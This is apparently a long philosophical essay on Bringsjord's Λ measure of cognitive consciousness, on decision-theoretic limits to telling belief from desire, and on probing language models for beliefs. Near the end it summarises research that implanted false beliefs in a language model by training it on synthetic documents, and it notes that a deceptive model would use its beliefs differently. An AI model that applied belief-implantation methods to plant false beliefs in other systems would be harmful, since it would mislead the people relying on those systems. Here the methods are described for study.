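The selection includes no value for nesting or desire. The partial specification in the draft stops at index 3, so it is unclear what the infinite score measures. Infinity is also not a natural number, so that entry doesn't fit the stated definition of Λ. The example shows what a table looks like for a morally complicated decision, but it can't be used to decide how to count.

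### From consciousness to intelligence

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu published a longer account in 2020, *The Theory of Cognitive Consciousness, and Λ (Lambda)*. Its twelve axioms for cognitive consciousness develop a system that the two published with Paul Bello in 2018. The paper also applies Λ to Descartes and to C. Auguste Dupin, the detective in Edgar Allan Poe's stories. In "The Purloined Letter", Dupin works out what a thief believes about the beliefs of the police, which gives him a nesting score of at least 3. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu consider it distinctive of Λ that a fictional character can score highly, which is possible because the method needs only formulas that a reader can extract from a story.

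In a 2023 chapter with James Oswald, they developed Λ into a theory of universal cognitive intelligence. The name recalls universal intelligence, a single-number measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Bringsjord, Bello and Oswald (2024), in *The Minimal Cognitive Grid+, Universal Cognition and Perceptual Performance*, summarise like this:

$$\Upsilon[a] = \sum_{\mu \in Envs} weight \cdot reward(a, \mu)$$

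The formula multiplies the reward that agent $a$ earns in each environment $\mu$ by a weight and adds up the results. It doesn't matter how the agent earns the reward, so an agent with no beliefs could in principle get the top score. Bringsjord, Bello and Oswald object that the score ignores a great deal of information about the agent.

But their own alternative, MCG+, also produces a single natural number, for an agent's "overall cognitive power". It combines the ratio of functional to structural components, the agent's cognitive faculties and the connections between them, and the agent's test scores. They plan to join MCG+ to universal cognitive intelligence. Bringsjord evidently sees uses for both a single number and a profile. *Variegated Common Sense Versus the Science of Universal Intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2025) describes another theory, universal common-sense intelligence, which also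 draws on Λ.

### Λ and Φ

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present Λ as a rival to Φ (phi), the measure in Tononi's integrated information theory. That theory is about phenomenal consciousness, such as what it is like to taste coffee or feel pain. It identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that this information requires physical integration, not just functional integration. Φ measures how much of this information a system has. Roughly, Φ is high if the system's parts affect one another so strongly that any way of dividing it would destroy a lot of information about its causes and effects.

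Φ is a graded quantity that the theory uses to measure the amount of consciousness. The 2018 draft is therefore wrong about Φ when it contrasts it with Λ, saying that Λ allows for degrees while Φ makes an agent either conscious or not. Bringsjord himself talks about systems having higher and lower Φ readings in a podcast interview, Mind Matters' *Consciousness Conundrum* (2024). The theory does also give a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is conscious at all, because a system qualifies only if its Φ is higher than that of any system overlapping with it. But Λ has a similar cut-off, since an agent with zeros throughout its table has no cognitive consciousness.

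Integrated information theory also gives a much richer description than the single score Φ. As Yemenici (2025) explains in *Cardinality Criterion for the Integrated Information Theory*, its two latest versions hold that every conscious experience is identical to a mathematical structure. Φ gives the amount of consciousness, and the structure is supposed to capture what the experience is like, though it has no separate entries for belief or desire.

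In the interview, Bringsjord objects to the theory with an example of two household robots. One has separately engineered modules for cooking and laundry, while the other integrates information across its tasks. He argues that the theory must count the integrated robot as more conscious, which is absurd because neither robot is conscious. But the robots he describes differ in how their software is organised, whereas Φ measures physical integration, which could be much the same in both if they ran on similar chips.

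His more basic complaint is that the theory attributes some consciousness to nearly everything, including his earphones. That may count against Φ as a measure of feeling, but it isn't evidence that Λ scores beliefs and desires correctly. Φ and Λ measure different things, so a system could have a high Φ and zeros throughout its Λ table.

### What the maxima ignore

A third child, Mia, reasons exactly as Pia does but misremembers where Sally put the marble. Her formulas are the same as Pia's, with "basket" replaced by "box". Mia gives the wrong answer, and several of her beliefs are false, but her Λ table is identical to Pia's because the framework scores the form of a belief, which can be the same whether the belief is true or false.

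The maxima also don't reflect how many beliefs an agent has or whether they are useful. An agent that has one thought about what Ann believes Bob believes gets the same nesting score as an agent that often has such thoughts. A short program could print "Ann believes that Bob believes that..." a hundred levels deep. Bringsjord would presumably reply that a stored string isn't a belief, since he requires attitudes to be "operative" in the agent. But the definition of Λ includes no test for that, so someone would have to check it separately.

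A low score also doesn't mean that a thought is easy. Bringsjord likes to test machines with the sentence "everyone likes anyone who likes someone who likes at least four dogs". When we move its quantifiers to the front, they all become "every": for every $x$, $y$ and $z$ and every four different dogs, if $y$ likes $z$ and $z$ likes the dogs, then $x$ likes $y$. These quantifiers form a single block, so a belief in this sentence scores 1 on index 1, the same as a belief that every box is empty.

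Λ could accommodate some of these points. Its index can be any natural number, so Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could add one index for the number of beliefs and another for the share that are true. Scoring accuracy would be a bigger change, because we can calculate the existing indices from the formulas alone, but to find out that Mia is wrong we also have to know where Sally put the marble.

### How the formalisation affects the score

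Finn's nesting score of 1 depends on an assumption about why he said "the box". Perhaps he did think about Sally's beliefs, but assumed that she believed what he did:

$$\mathbf{B}(f, 3, \mathbf{B}(s, 3, In(marble, box, 3)))$$

His answer would be the same, but he would now score 2 for nesting, like Pia, so a lack of nesting wouldn't explain his failure. We can't tell from his answer which formula is right, and we would need further tests to fill in his table.

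Small choices of notation also affect the scores. The formulas above use $In(marble, box, 3)$ to mean that the marble is in the box at time 3. In the calculus that Bringsjord and colleagues describe, this would be $holds(in(marble, box), 3)$, which has one more layer and so scores 2 for extensional depth instead of 1. If we measured time in minutes instead of numbered steps, Pia's time span could go from 2 to 20. A comparison between two agents is meaningful only if the same conventions apply to both.

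It is harder to decide which beliefs to count. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it, and so on without end. If we counted all these beliefs, every believer would score infinity for nesting. The index can distinguish agents only if we count the beliefs an agent has actually formed and not those that merely follow from them. It isn't obvious where to draw that line for a person or an animal.

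This affects one of Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's main claims for Λ, which is that it explains the large gap between human and animal minds. They make this claim because they doubt that any other animal can reach third-order belief. In Intelligent Design the Future's *What Separates AI From the Qualities of the Human Mind* (2026), a rebroadcast of a 2024 conversation, Bringsjord discusses an example he attributes to Dennett. A dog might believe that one family member believes that another put food in its bowl. Bringsjord calls this a third-order belief and reports that Dennett was willing to allow it. By the draft's counting, the sentence contains only two beliefs, the dog's and the family member's. So even Bringsjord's informal counts don't always match his formal ones, and a difference of one level can change which side of the supposed gap the dog is on.

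### Why machine-learning systems score zero

According to the 2018 draft, AI systems based purely on machine learning "would appear to have no cognitive consciousness whatsoever". Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reason that Λ needs formulas as input, and such systems don't contain any. They expected resistance to this claim and welcomed a debate. In the 2024 conversation, Bringsjord was more confident and said he could prove it for a language model that is a pure neural network. He argued that such a model contains only numbers changing over time, and no structure that corresponds to an agent believing a proposition. He also cited the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who complained that statistical systems don't know anything, let alone know that they know it.

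The argument depends on a view of belief close to Fodor's. But even on that view, the internal representation that functions as a belief needn't look like a formula. It could be a pattern spread over many numbers, and researchers have methods for finding such patterns in neural networks. So a network may have beliefs even if nobody wrote any formulas into it.

On Dennett's view, the absence of formulas doesn't matter if attributing beliefs to the system reliably predicts what it does. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also start from observations of what language models do. They combine these with assumptions about how mental states depend on one another, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They reject the reasoning of the "Just an X" sceptic, their name for someone who dismisses a system by describing its machinery. A human brain described at that level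 also looks like nothing but cells exchanging chemicals.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu apply different standards to different agents. They credit people with third-order beliefs because of what people can understand, though they haven't found formulas in human brains. Bringsjord accepts that dogs have beliefs because of how dogs behave. Dupin is a fictional character, and his formulas come from a description of what he says and does. If such a description is enough, we could write one for a language model, and the model would then score above zero. But we don't yet have a score for any human being if only formulas inside the system count.

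Bringsjord could answer that the behaviour of language models doesn't justify attributing nested beliefs to them, and some of his remarks suggest this. He reported in 2024 that Govindarajulu had tested OpenAI's o1-preview and found that it couldn't plan how to change another agent's mental states when those states were layered. He also wrote that year, with Bello and Oswald, that OpenAI's GPT models couldn't answer questions about a picture, though many young children can. In his 2025 abstract, Bringsjord imagines advising the United Nations on an offer from aliens, and dismisses advice based on foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as nearly useless.

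These claims are about particular abilities, so a later model's success could refute them. In the conversation, Bringsjord gave no details of the o1-preview test, and the model dates from 2024, so we can infer little from the result about newer systems. The argument from the absence of formulas is different, because no test performance could change its conclusion. A language model could pass every false-belief test and still score zero throughout the table, while Finn, who fails, would score 1 for nesting.

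The claim about zero applies only to a pure language model. The party-planning agent in Park's simulated town stores its goal as an English sentence, which someone could translate into a formula with the operator **D**. The agent would then score above zero for desire, although the language model that does all its reasoning would score zero by itself.

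## Are belief, desire, intention and knowledge separable?

A Λ table gives belief, desire, intention and knowledge separate rows, but their scores are not all separable. The scores for knowledge and belief limit each other, so an agent can't combine any score for one with any score for the other. The scores for belief and desire are hard to measure apart, even if they can vary freely. Similarly, a ball of any mass can move at any speed, but if we know only its momentum, which is mass multiplied by speed, we can't tell a heavy slow ball from a light fast one.

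### Knowledge and belief

Suppose we test an agent on 100 statements. Let $b$ be the number it believes, $t$ the number it believes that are true, and $k$ the number it knows. Most philosophers hold that an agent knows only what is true and what it believes, so:

$$k \le t \le b$$

An agent that believes 40 of the statements can't know 70 of them. Λ has the same limit if we add to an agent's formulas the beliefs that its knowledge implies. Every knowledge formula then has a matching belief formula of the same complexity, so no entry for belief can be lower than the entry for knowledge in the same column.

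A few philosophers deny that knowing something requires believing it. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who thinks he knows no English history, gets several dates right in a quiz, and takes himself to be guessing. Radford thought that the man knew the dates without believing them. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) gave similar stories to ordinary people, who were much more willing to say that someone knew a fact than that she believed it. One reply is that the man does believe the dates but doesn't realise it. If Radford is right, $k$ can exceed $b$ for an unconfident agent, though $k$ can't exceed the number of true statements on the test.

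Besides truth and justification, the traditional account of knowledge needs a condition to rule out luck, since a person who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time. Even on this account, we have to count knowledge separately, because we can't work out how many beliefs are both true and justified from the totals for each. If 60 of an agent's 100 beliefs are true and 60 are justified, anywhere from 20 to 60 could be both.

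Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), agrees that knowledge implies belief but denies that it is belief with extra ingredients. Being red likewise implies being coloured, but no property other than redness itself can be added to being coloured to make a thing red. He also argues that knowledge explains some actions better than true belief does. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only a true belief that there was a diamond in the house, it might have rested on someone telling him, falsely, that the diamond was under the bed, and he would have given up after looking there.

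An agent can't know more statements than it believes. A profile can allow for this limit by reporting $k/b$, the share of an agent's beliefs that amount to knowledge. An agent that believes 40 statements and knows 10 of them scores 0.25. The share can range from 0 to 1 however many beliefs the agent has, as long as it has at least one.

### Can intention be reduced?

Bratman argues that intention is a state of its own because of what it does. An intention settles a question that desires leave open, resists reconsideration, and makes the agent look for means and rule out incompatible plans. In one of his examples, he has time to stop at one of two bookshops and finds them equally attractive. His desires don't favour either shop, and he has no belief about which one he will visit until he decides, so deciding adds something that wasn't already in his desires or beliefs.

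One reductive reply is that intending to do something is just believing that you will do it. *Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention* (Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier, 2020) reports that supporters of this view point out that we use the same sentences to express both, such as "I am going to leave". This evidence is weak, because we also use ordinary statements to express attitudes that aren't beliefs, as in "I'd like to know what time it is". Bratman also gives a counterexample in which he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doubts that he will, because he tends to cycle home on autopilot.

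Other philosophers reduce intention to desire. Neil Sinhababu argues that a desire, combined with a belief about how to satisfy it, can already motivate action. Toyoshima and colleagues object that desires are less directly connected to action than intentions are. A cold man may want to be warm and want even more to save energy, but if he intends to switch on the heater, he has settled that conflict. One answer, from Michael Ridge's "Humean Intentions" (1998), is that an intention is a desire that no rival outweighs, together with a desire to stop deliberating. Bratman could still ask why wanting to stop deliberating would lead him to choose one bookshop over the other.

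We can use separate scores without settling this dispute. Temperature reduces to the motion of molecules, but we still need thermometers to measure it. Two copies of Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system could have the same beliefs about the wind and the same objectives, yet one could keep to its landing order while the other recalculates whenever the wind changes. A reductionist can describe this as a difference in how much each system wants to stop deliberating, but a desire score that covered only the landing objectives would be the same for both.

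### Lewis on desire as belief

A score for desire would be redundant if wanting something were just believing that it would be good. David Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988), and again in a 1996 sequel, that this view conflicts with decision theory. For any proposition $A$, let $Å$ be the proposition that $A$ would be good. The view is then that the strength of an agent's desire for $A$ always equals its degree of belief in $Å$:

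$$V(A) = C(Å)$$

A small example shows the conflict. A councillor thinks it is 50% likely that a bypass will be built and 50% likely that it would be good, and she treats these as unrelated, so there are four equally likely cases. In the version of decision theory Lewis uses, her desire for the bypass depends on how good she expects things to be if it is built. If a good bypass counts as 1 and any other as 0, her desire is 0.5, because the bypass is good in half of the cases in which it is built. This matches her belief that it would be good.

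A colleague she trusts now tells her that the bypass will be built, or that it would be good, or both. This eliminates only the case in which neither is true, leaving three equally likely cases. The bypass would be good in two of them, so her belief rises to 2/3. But the news rules out none of the cases in which it is built, and it would still be good in half of them. Her desire stays at 0.5 and no longer equals her belief. Lewis proved that no choice of $Å$ avoids this, except in trivial cases.

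Huw Price (1989) replied that desire should equal the belief that $A$ would be good *given that* $A$ *is true*, written $C(Å \mid A)$. In the example, that belief is 0.5 both before and after the news. Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) suggested that "it would be good" expresses different propositions for people in different states of mind, in which case the councillor's two beliefs aren't about the same thing. Richard Bradley and Christian List (2009) questioned Lewis's assumption that her desire for the bypass should stay the same if she learns that it will be built. After the colleague's remark, learning this would lower her belief that it would be good from 2/3 to 1/2. They argued that her desire should then change too, and that Lewis's conflict arises only when facts and values are correlated in this way.

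Bradley and List's reply seems to me the strongest defence of the link between desire and belief, but it wouldn't make a desire score redundant in practice.

 The whole debate concerns ideally rational agents. A smoker can be certain that another cigarette would be bad for her and want it anyway.

### What choices reveal about belief and desire

In standard decision theory, belief and desire pass one strict test of independence. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper on what probabilities and utilities represent, counts two factors in a theory as independent if any permitted value of one can go with any permitted value of the other. Standard decision theory measures beliefs by probabilities and desires by utilities, and any set of probabilities can go with any set of utilities.

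Measuring them is harder. Suppose a woman going for a walk takes an umbrella, and we want to work out her beliefs and desires from this choice. Two descriptions fit it equally well:

| | Rain | Sun | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Description A: probability** | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| **Description B: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the umbrella | 4 | 6 | 5 |
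| Leave it | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

To get from A to B, we double the probability of rain and halve the utilities in rain, then cut the probability of sun by a third and multiply the utilities in sun by 1.5. The products stay the same, as momentum does if we double a ball's mass and halve its speed. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. If probabilities $p$ and utilities $u$ fit an agent's choices, so do any other probabilities $q$ that give every state some chance, as long as we rescale the utilities in each state $s$:

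$$u_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

The difference would affect a profile. If it rains on a quarter of days, the woman's beliefs about the weather are accurate under description A and far too pessimistic under description B.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory seems to solve the problem. It separates states of the world, such as rain, from outcomes the agent cares about, such as winning a prize. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with utilities that are fixed except for their zero point and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing between a bet that wins a prize if a coin lands heads and a bet that wins the same prize if it lands tails. If she wants the prize equally in both cases, her choice shows which result she thinks more likely.

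We offer the woman a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it is sunny, and she chooses sun. Under description A, she chooses it because she thinks sun is three times as likely as rain. Under description B, she thinks them equally likely but values £10 three times as much in the sun. If we assume that £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, we can rule out description B. This assumption is called state-independent utility, and the uniqueness in Savage's theorem depends on it.

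His axioms don't guarantee it. One requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and another requires that the size of a prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. Baccelli shows that both descriptions satisfy these axioms, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by the same positive number doesn't change their order. We therefore can't tell from her choices between such bets whether £10 is worth three times as much to her in the sun.

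Baccelli illustrates this with an example from Mark Schervish and colleagues about two currencies. Suppose a trader values every pound equally and is indifferent between receiving a prize in pounds if one party wins and receiving the same prize if the other wins. We would infer that he gives each party a 50% chance. But suppose a dollar will be worth one pound if the first party wins and two pounds if the second does. A dollar staked on the second party is then worth twice as much to him as a dollar staked on the first, and someone who assumed that dollars had a constant value would infer that he gives the first party only a one-third chance.

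Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't solve the problem either. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating "lemonade in hot weather" as a separate outcome. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including one that assigns "lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which it is cold.

Whether the woman's choices leave out a real fact depends on what probabilities represent. Some philosophers, whom *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls constructivists, think probabilities only summarise preferences. On that view, A and B differ only in notation, and a separate score for belief partly reflects our choice of notation. Realists think beliefs help to cause preferences. They can accept that some changes, such as multiplying every probability by ten, only change the notation, like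 measuring a table in different units. But they think there is a real psychological difference between thinking rain as likely as sun and thinking it a third as likely, even if a person's choices don't reveal it.

### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't need Savage's separation of states from outcomes. Agents have beliefs and desires about the same propositions, including propositions about what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula for the desirability of a proposition $p$ that could be true in several ways $p_i$:

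$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$$

So the desirability of a weekend away is an average of how good it would be in each kind of weather, weighted by how likely each kind is if we go. Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that connects this formula to preferences, but the theorem doesn't give a unique set of probabilities. Here are two descriptions of one person's attitudes to the weather:

| | Sunny | Dull | Stormy |
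|---|---|---|---|
| First probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First desirability | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Second probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second desirability | 0.67 | 0 | −1.33 |

A storm is more likely than sun in the first description, but sun is twice as likely as a storm in the second. Both produce the same preferences, even between mixed propositions. For example, "sunny or dull" has a desirability of 0.8 in the first and about 0.57 in the second, and in both it ranks between "sunny" and "dull". We get the second description by multiplying each probability by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}Des$ and dividing each desirability by the same number. This keeps every proposition in the same order of preference, because $Des/(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}Des)$ rises whenever $Des$ does.

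*Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) points out that in Jeffrey's full theory, which has infinitely many propositions, two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order of likelihood are identical. So when an agent's preferences don't determine its probabilities, they don't fully determine how it ranks propositions by likelihood either.

A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the LessWrong forum, mentions two ways to restore uniqueness. One is to assume that outcomes can be good or bad without limit. The method in the table then fails, because a bad enough outcome would get a negative probability. The other is to start from judgments about which propositions are more likely. That would work, but it takes some beliefs as given instead of inferring them from preferences.

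### Agents that may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value. People often don't, and neither do many artificial agents. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The agent's behaviour, or policy, is $\pi = p(R)$. Even an observer who knows the whole policy can't infer a unique planner and reward function, because any reward function would produce the same policy when combined with some planner.

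For example, suppose a man always takes an umbrella in the rain and leaves it at home in the sun. These explanations all fit:

| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| To stay dry and travel light | Sensibly |
| To get wet and carry needless things | He always does the opposite of what would help |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine whatever he wants |
| To perform exactly the actions he performs | He does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

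We would normally reject the strange explanations because they seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that this measure doesn't rule the strange explanations out. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the description of the perverse man is about as simple as that of the sensible one. The description of the man with a fixed routine is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a list of what he does.

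Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic description of a person is more complex than the simplest explanations of their behavior. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic model of how a person plans has to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about complexity as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

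For prediction, it doesn't matter which explanation we use. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about physical theories that always give identical predictions. But it matters to someone who wants to help the man, because they should give him a raincoat if one explanation is right and hide it if another is. In a profile, the same behaviour could support opposite scores for desire.

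Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about one another's motives. An investigator who takes Dennett's intentional stance makes a strong normative assumption by treating the system as rational from the start. This may be a good way to ascribe beliefs and desires, but the investigator can't then use the same behaviour to measure how rational the system is.

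### Evidence beyond choices

The simplest extra evidence is the agent's own report. If we ask the woman with the umbrella how likely rain is and she says 25%, that favours description A. Some decision theorists accept such reports, although doing so breaks the rule that beliefs must be revealed by choices. To rely on her answer, we have to assume that she is sincere, understands percentages, and is reporting the same belief that guides her choice. The last assumption is especially doubtful for a language model, which could produce a sensible figure that plays no part in what it does next.

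We can also infer an agent's beliefs from what it has been told. Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, attribute a belief to an agent if it has received information that something is so and nothing to the contrary since. This lets us identify beliefs without first working out desires. But it assumes that the agent never forgets, never distrusts a source, and never draws its own conclusions. Jonker and colleagues present the method as a simple starting point that others can extend.

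Choices are more informative when the agent can influence the state of the world. Suppose the woman already has her umbrella and we give her a button that makes rain certain. Under description A, she would press it, because carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to her in the rain and 4 in the sun. Under description B, the values are 4 and 6, so she would not press it. This assumes that she believes the button works and doesn't care whether she causes the rain. Many decision theorists have thought that choices can identify beliefs only in cases like this. Baccelli disagrees, arguing that the problem is less severe for agents who depart from expected utility in certain ways.

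In software, we can inspect and change internal states directly. If a program stores a forecast of a 0.25 chance of rain in one place and a table of goals in another, we can change the forecast, leave the goals alone, and see whether its choices change as they should. An engineer can test intention similarly, by slightly changing the program's beliefs after it has adopted a plan and checking whether it reconsiders. These tests work only if we have correctly identified what each internal state represents, and if changing one doesn't disturb the others. To test for knowledge, we would also have to check the forecast against the weather.

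Some programs have no separate parts for belief and desire. A simple learning system might store only two values learned from past rewards, 5 for taking the umbrella and 4.5 for leaving it. It makes the same choice as a program with a forecast and goals, but if we show it a new forecast of certain sunshine, it still takes the umbrella until further experience changes the stored values. Nothing in the system supports description A over description B, so separate scores for its belief about rain and its desire to stay dry would not measure anything.

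## How can belief and knowledge be scored in AI systems?

A language model contains billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a belief, whereas a BDI program stores its beliefs in a form an investigator can read. The investigator of a language model first has to find a state that works like belief. Otherwise the score may measure nothing, as with the learning system and its two stored values.

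### What makes an internal state a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking for a language model's beliefs in its internal computations. Betting is a standard way to find out what a person believes, but a language model can't collect its winnings and might not care about them. An investigator can, however, read and change any number in the network and restart the model from the same state as often as necessary.

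The main tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. To build one, an investigator gives the model many true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "penguins can fly", and records the activations for each. The investigator trains the probe on these records and tests it on new statements. The probe never receives the statements themselves, so Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Many probes use only a weighted sum of the activations:

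$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. This amounts to searching for a direction along which the activations for true statements lie further than those for false ones.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the test's true statements from its false ones. The model might still not believe any of those statements. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

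| Standard | What it requires | How to test a probe against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly matches the truth on settled questions that the model should get right | Try new statements with known answers |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and doesn't change with rewording | Compare readings for "A", "not A" and "A and B" |
| Uniformity | The state has the same form in different subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on plants |
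| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Alter the activations and see whether the output changes to match |

Accuracy alone is too weak a measure of belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did well on simple statements, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. The probes had apparently found a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Many properties do, including being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners. These are hard to rule out because investigators can test accuracy only on questions with settled answers.

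Coherence alone is an inadequate test for a similar reason. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes to give consistent answers without labels for which statements were true, and these probes also did badly on negations. A probe could also pass the coherence test by tracking what most Westerners believe, since those beliefs are fairly coherent too.

There is also some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model could track the truth differently in each subject, but an investigator couldn't then use a probe from one subject to discover its beliefs about another.

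They illustrate use with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If an investigator shifted the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switched from the umbrella to the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been relying on the belief. Such tests are difficult in general, because a model that aims to deceive would use its true beliefs differently from one that aims to inform.

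Even if a state must be accurate to count as a belief, a model can still get a low score for accuracy if investigators use different questions to identify the state and to score it. For example, they can identify the state with questions about penguins and Paris, then score its accuracy on medicine or tax law, where the model may have many false beliefs.

### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

For plain beliefs, accuracy is the share that are true. For degrees of belief, investigators can use the Brier score, which gives a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if a statement with probability $x$ is true and $x^2$ if it is false. Someone whose real degree of belief is $p$ but who reports $x$ should expect a penalty of:

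$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $x=p$, so she does best by reporting what she actually thinks.

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. Suppose 60 of 100 statements are true. An agent that gives every statement 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the true statements from the false ones, and its average Brier penalty is 0.24. Another agent gives 0.8 to every true statement and 0.2 to every false one. Its penalty is only 0.04, but it is badly calibrated, because everything it considers 80% likely is true. A profile should therefore report both calibration and the Brier penalty. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing calibration with claims that a model couldn't reasonably be sure about, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

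We can score coherence without knowing which statements are true. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so if a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.7 to "Paris is not the capital of France", the sum is off by 0.6. An investigator could average this error over many pairs, and could also average the difference between the probabilities of a statement and its rewording, which should be equal. A large error might mean that the model is incoherent or that the probe is bad, and only further tests of the probe can distinguish the two.

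### Stability and use

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model can hold a belief by implanting false claims in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 24 claims, from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They compared three ways of implanting a claim. The simplest was to assert it in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts. The second was to edit the numbers in the network that seem to store the relevant fact. The third was to train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks from a world where the claim is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

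Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used the claim about cakes by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these requests mentioned the claim. Both the prompted model and the model trained on documents tended to give answers that fitted all but the most absurd implanted claims. The edited model gave such answers much less often.

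The results differed when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told each model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Letting a similarly trained model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer made almost no difference.

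Use and stability need separate scores because the prompted model did well on use and badly on stability. A model can also get mixed results on a single claim. One model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The probes gave mixed results as well. Ordinary truth probes, which Slocum and colleagues trained on general knowledge, classified most of the prompted claims as true, even though the model would abandon them under pressure. A stricter test used a smaller model and 60 subjects: 20 with an implanted false claim, 20 with an implanted true claim, and 20 left alone. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 59 of the subjects and tested whether they could detect falsehood in the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. This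 doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the detected claims, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up a trace of that.

A high stability score isn't always good. Slocum and colleagues challenged false claims, so a model that responded well to evidence would have abandoned them. An agent that never changed its mind would get full marks. It would be more informative to report how often an agent keeps true beliefs when given bad arguments, and how often it drops false ones when given good arguments.

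### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

The usual way to test whether a model knows something is to ask it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks possible answers. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and count the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

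A random ranking would get about 0.5. The result also depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The researchers scored each answer by the probability that the model would produce it, by the probability that the model would call it true when asked, and by a probe on the model's activations.

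| Answer | Correct? | Producing it | Calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
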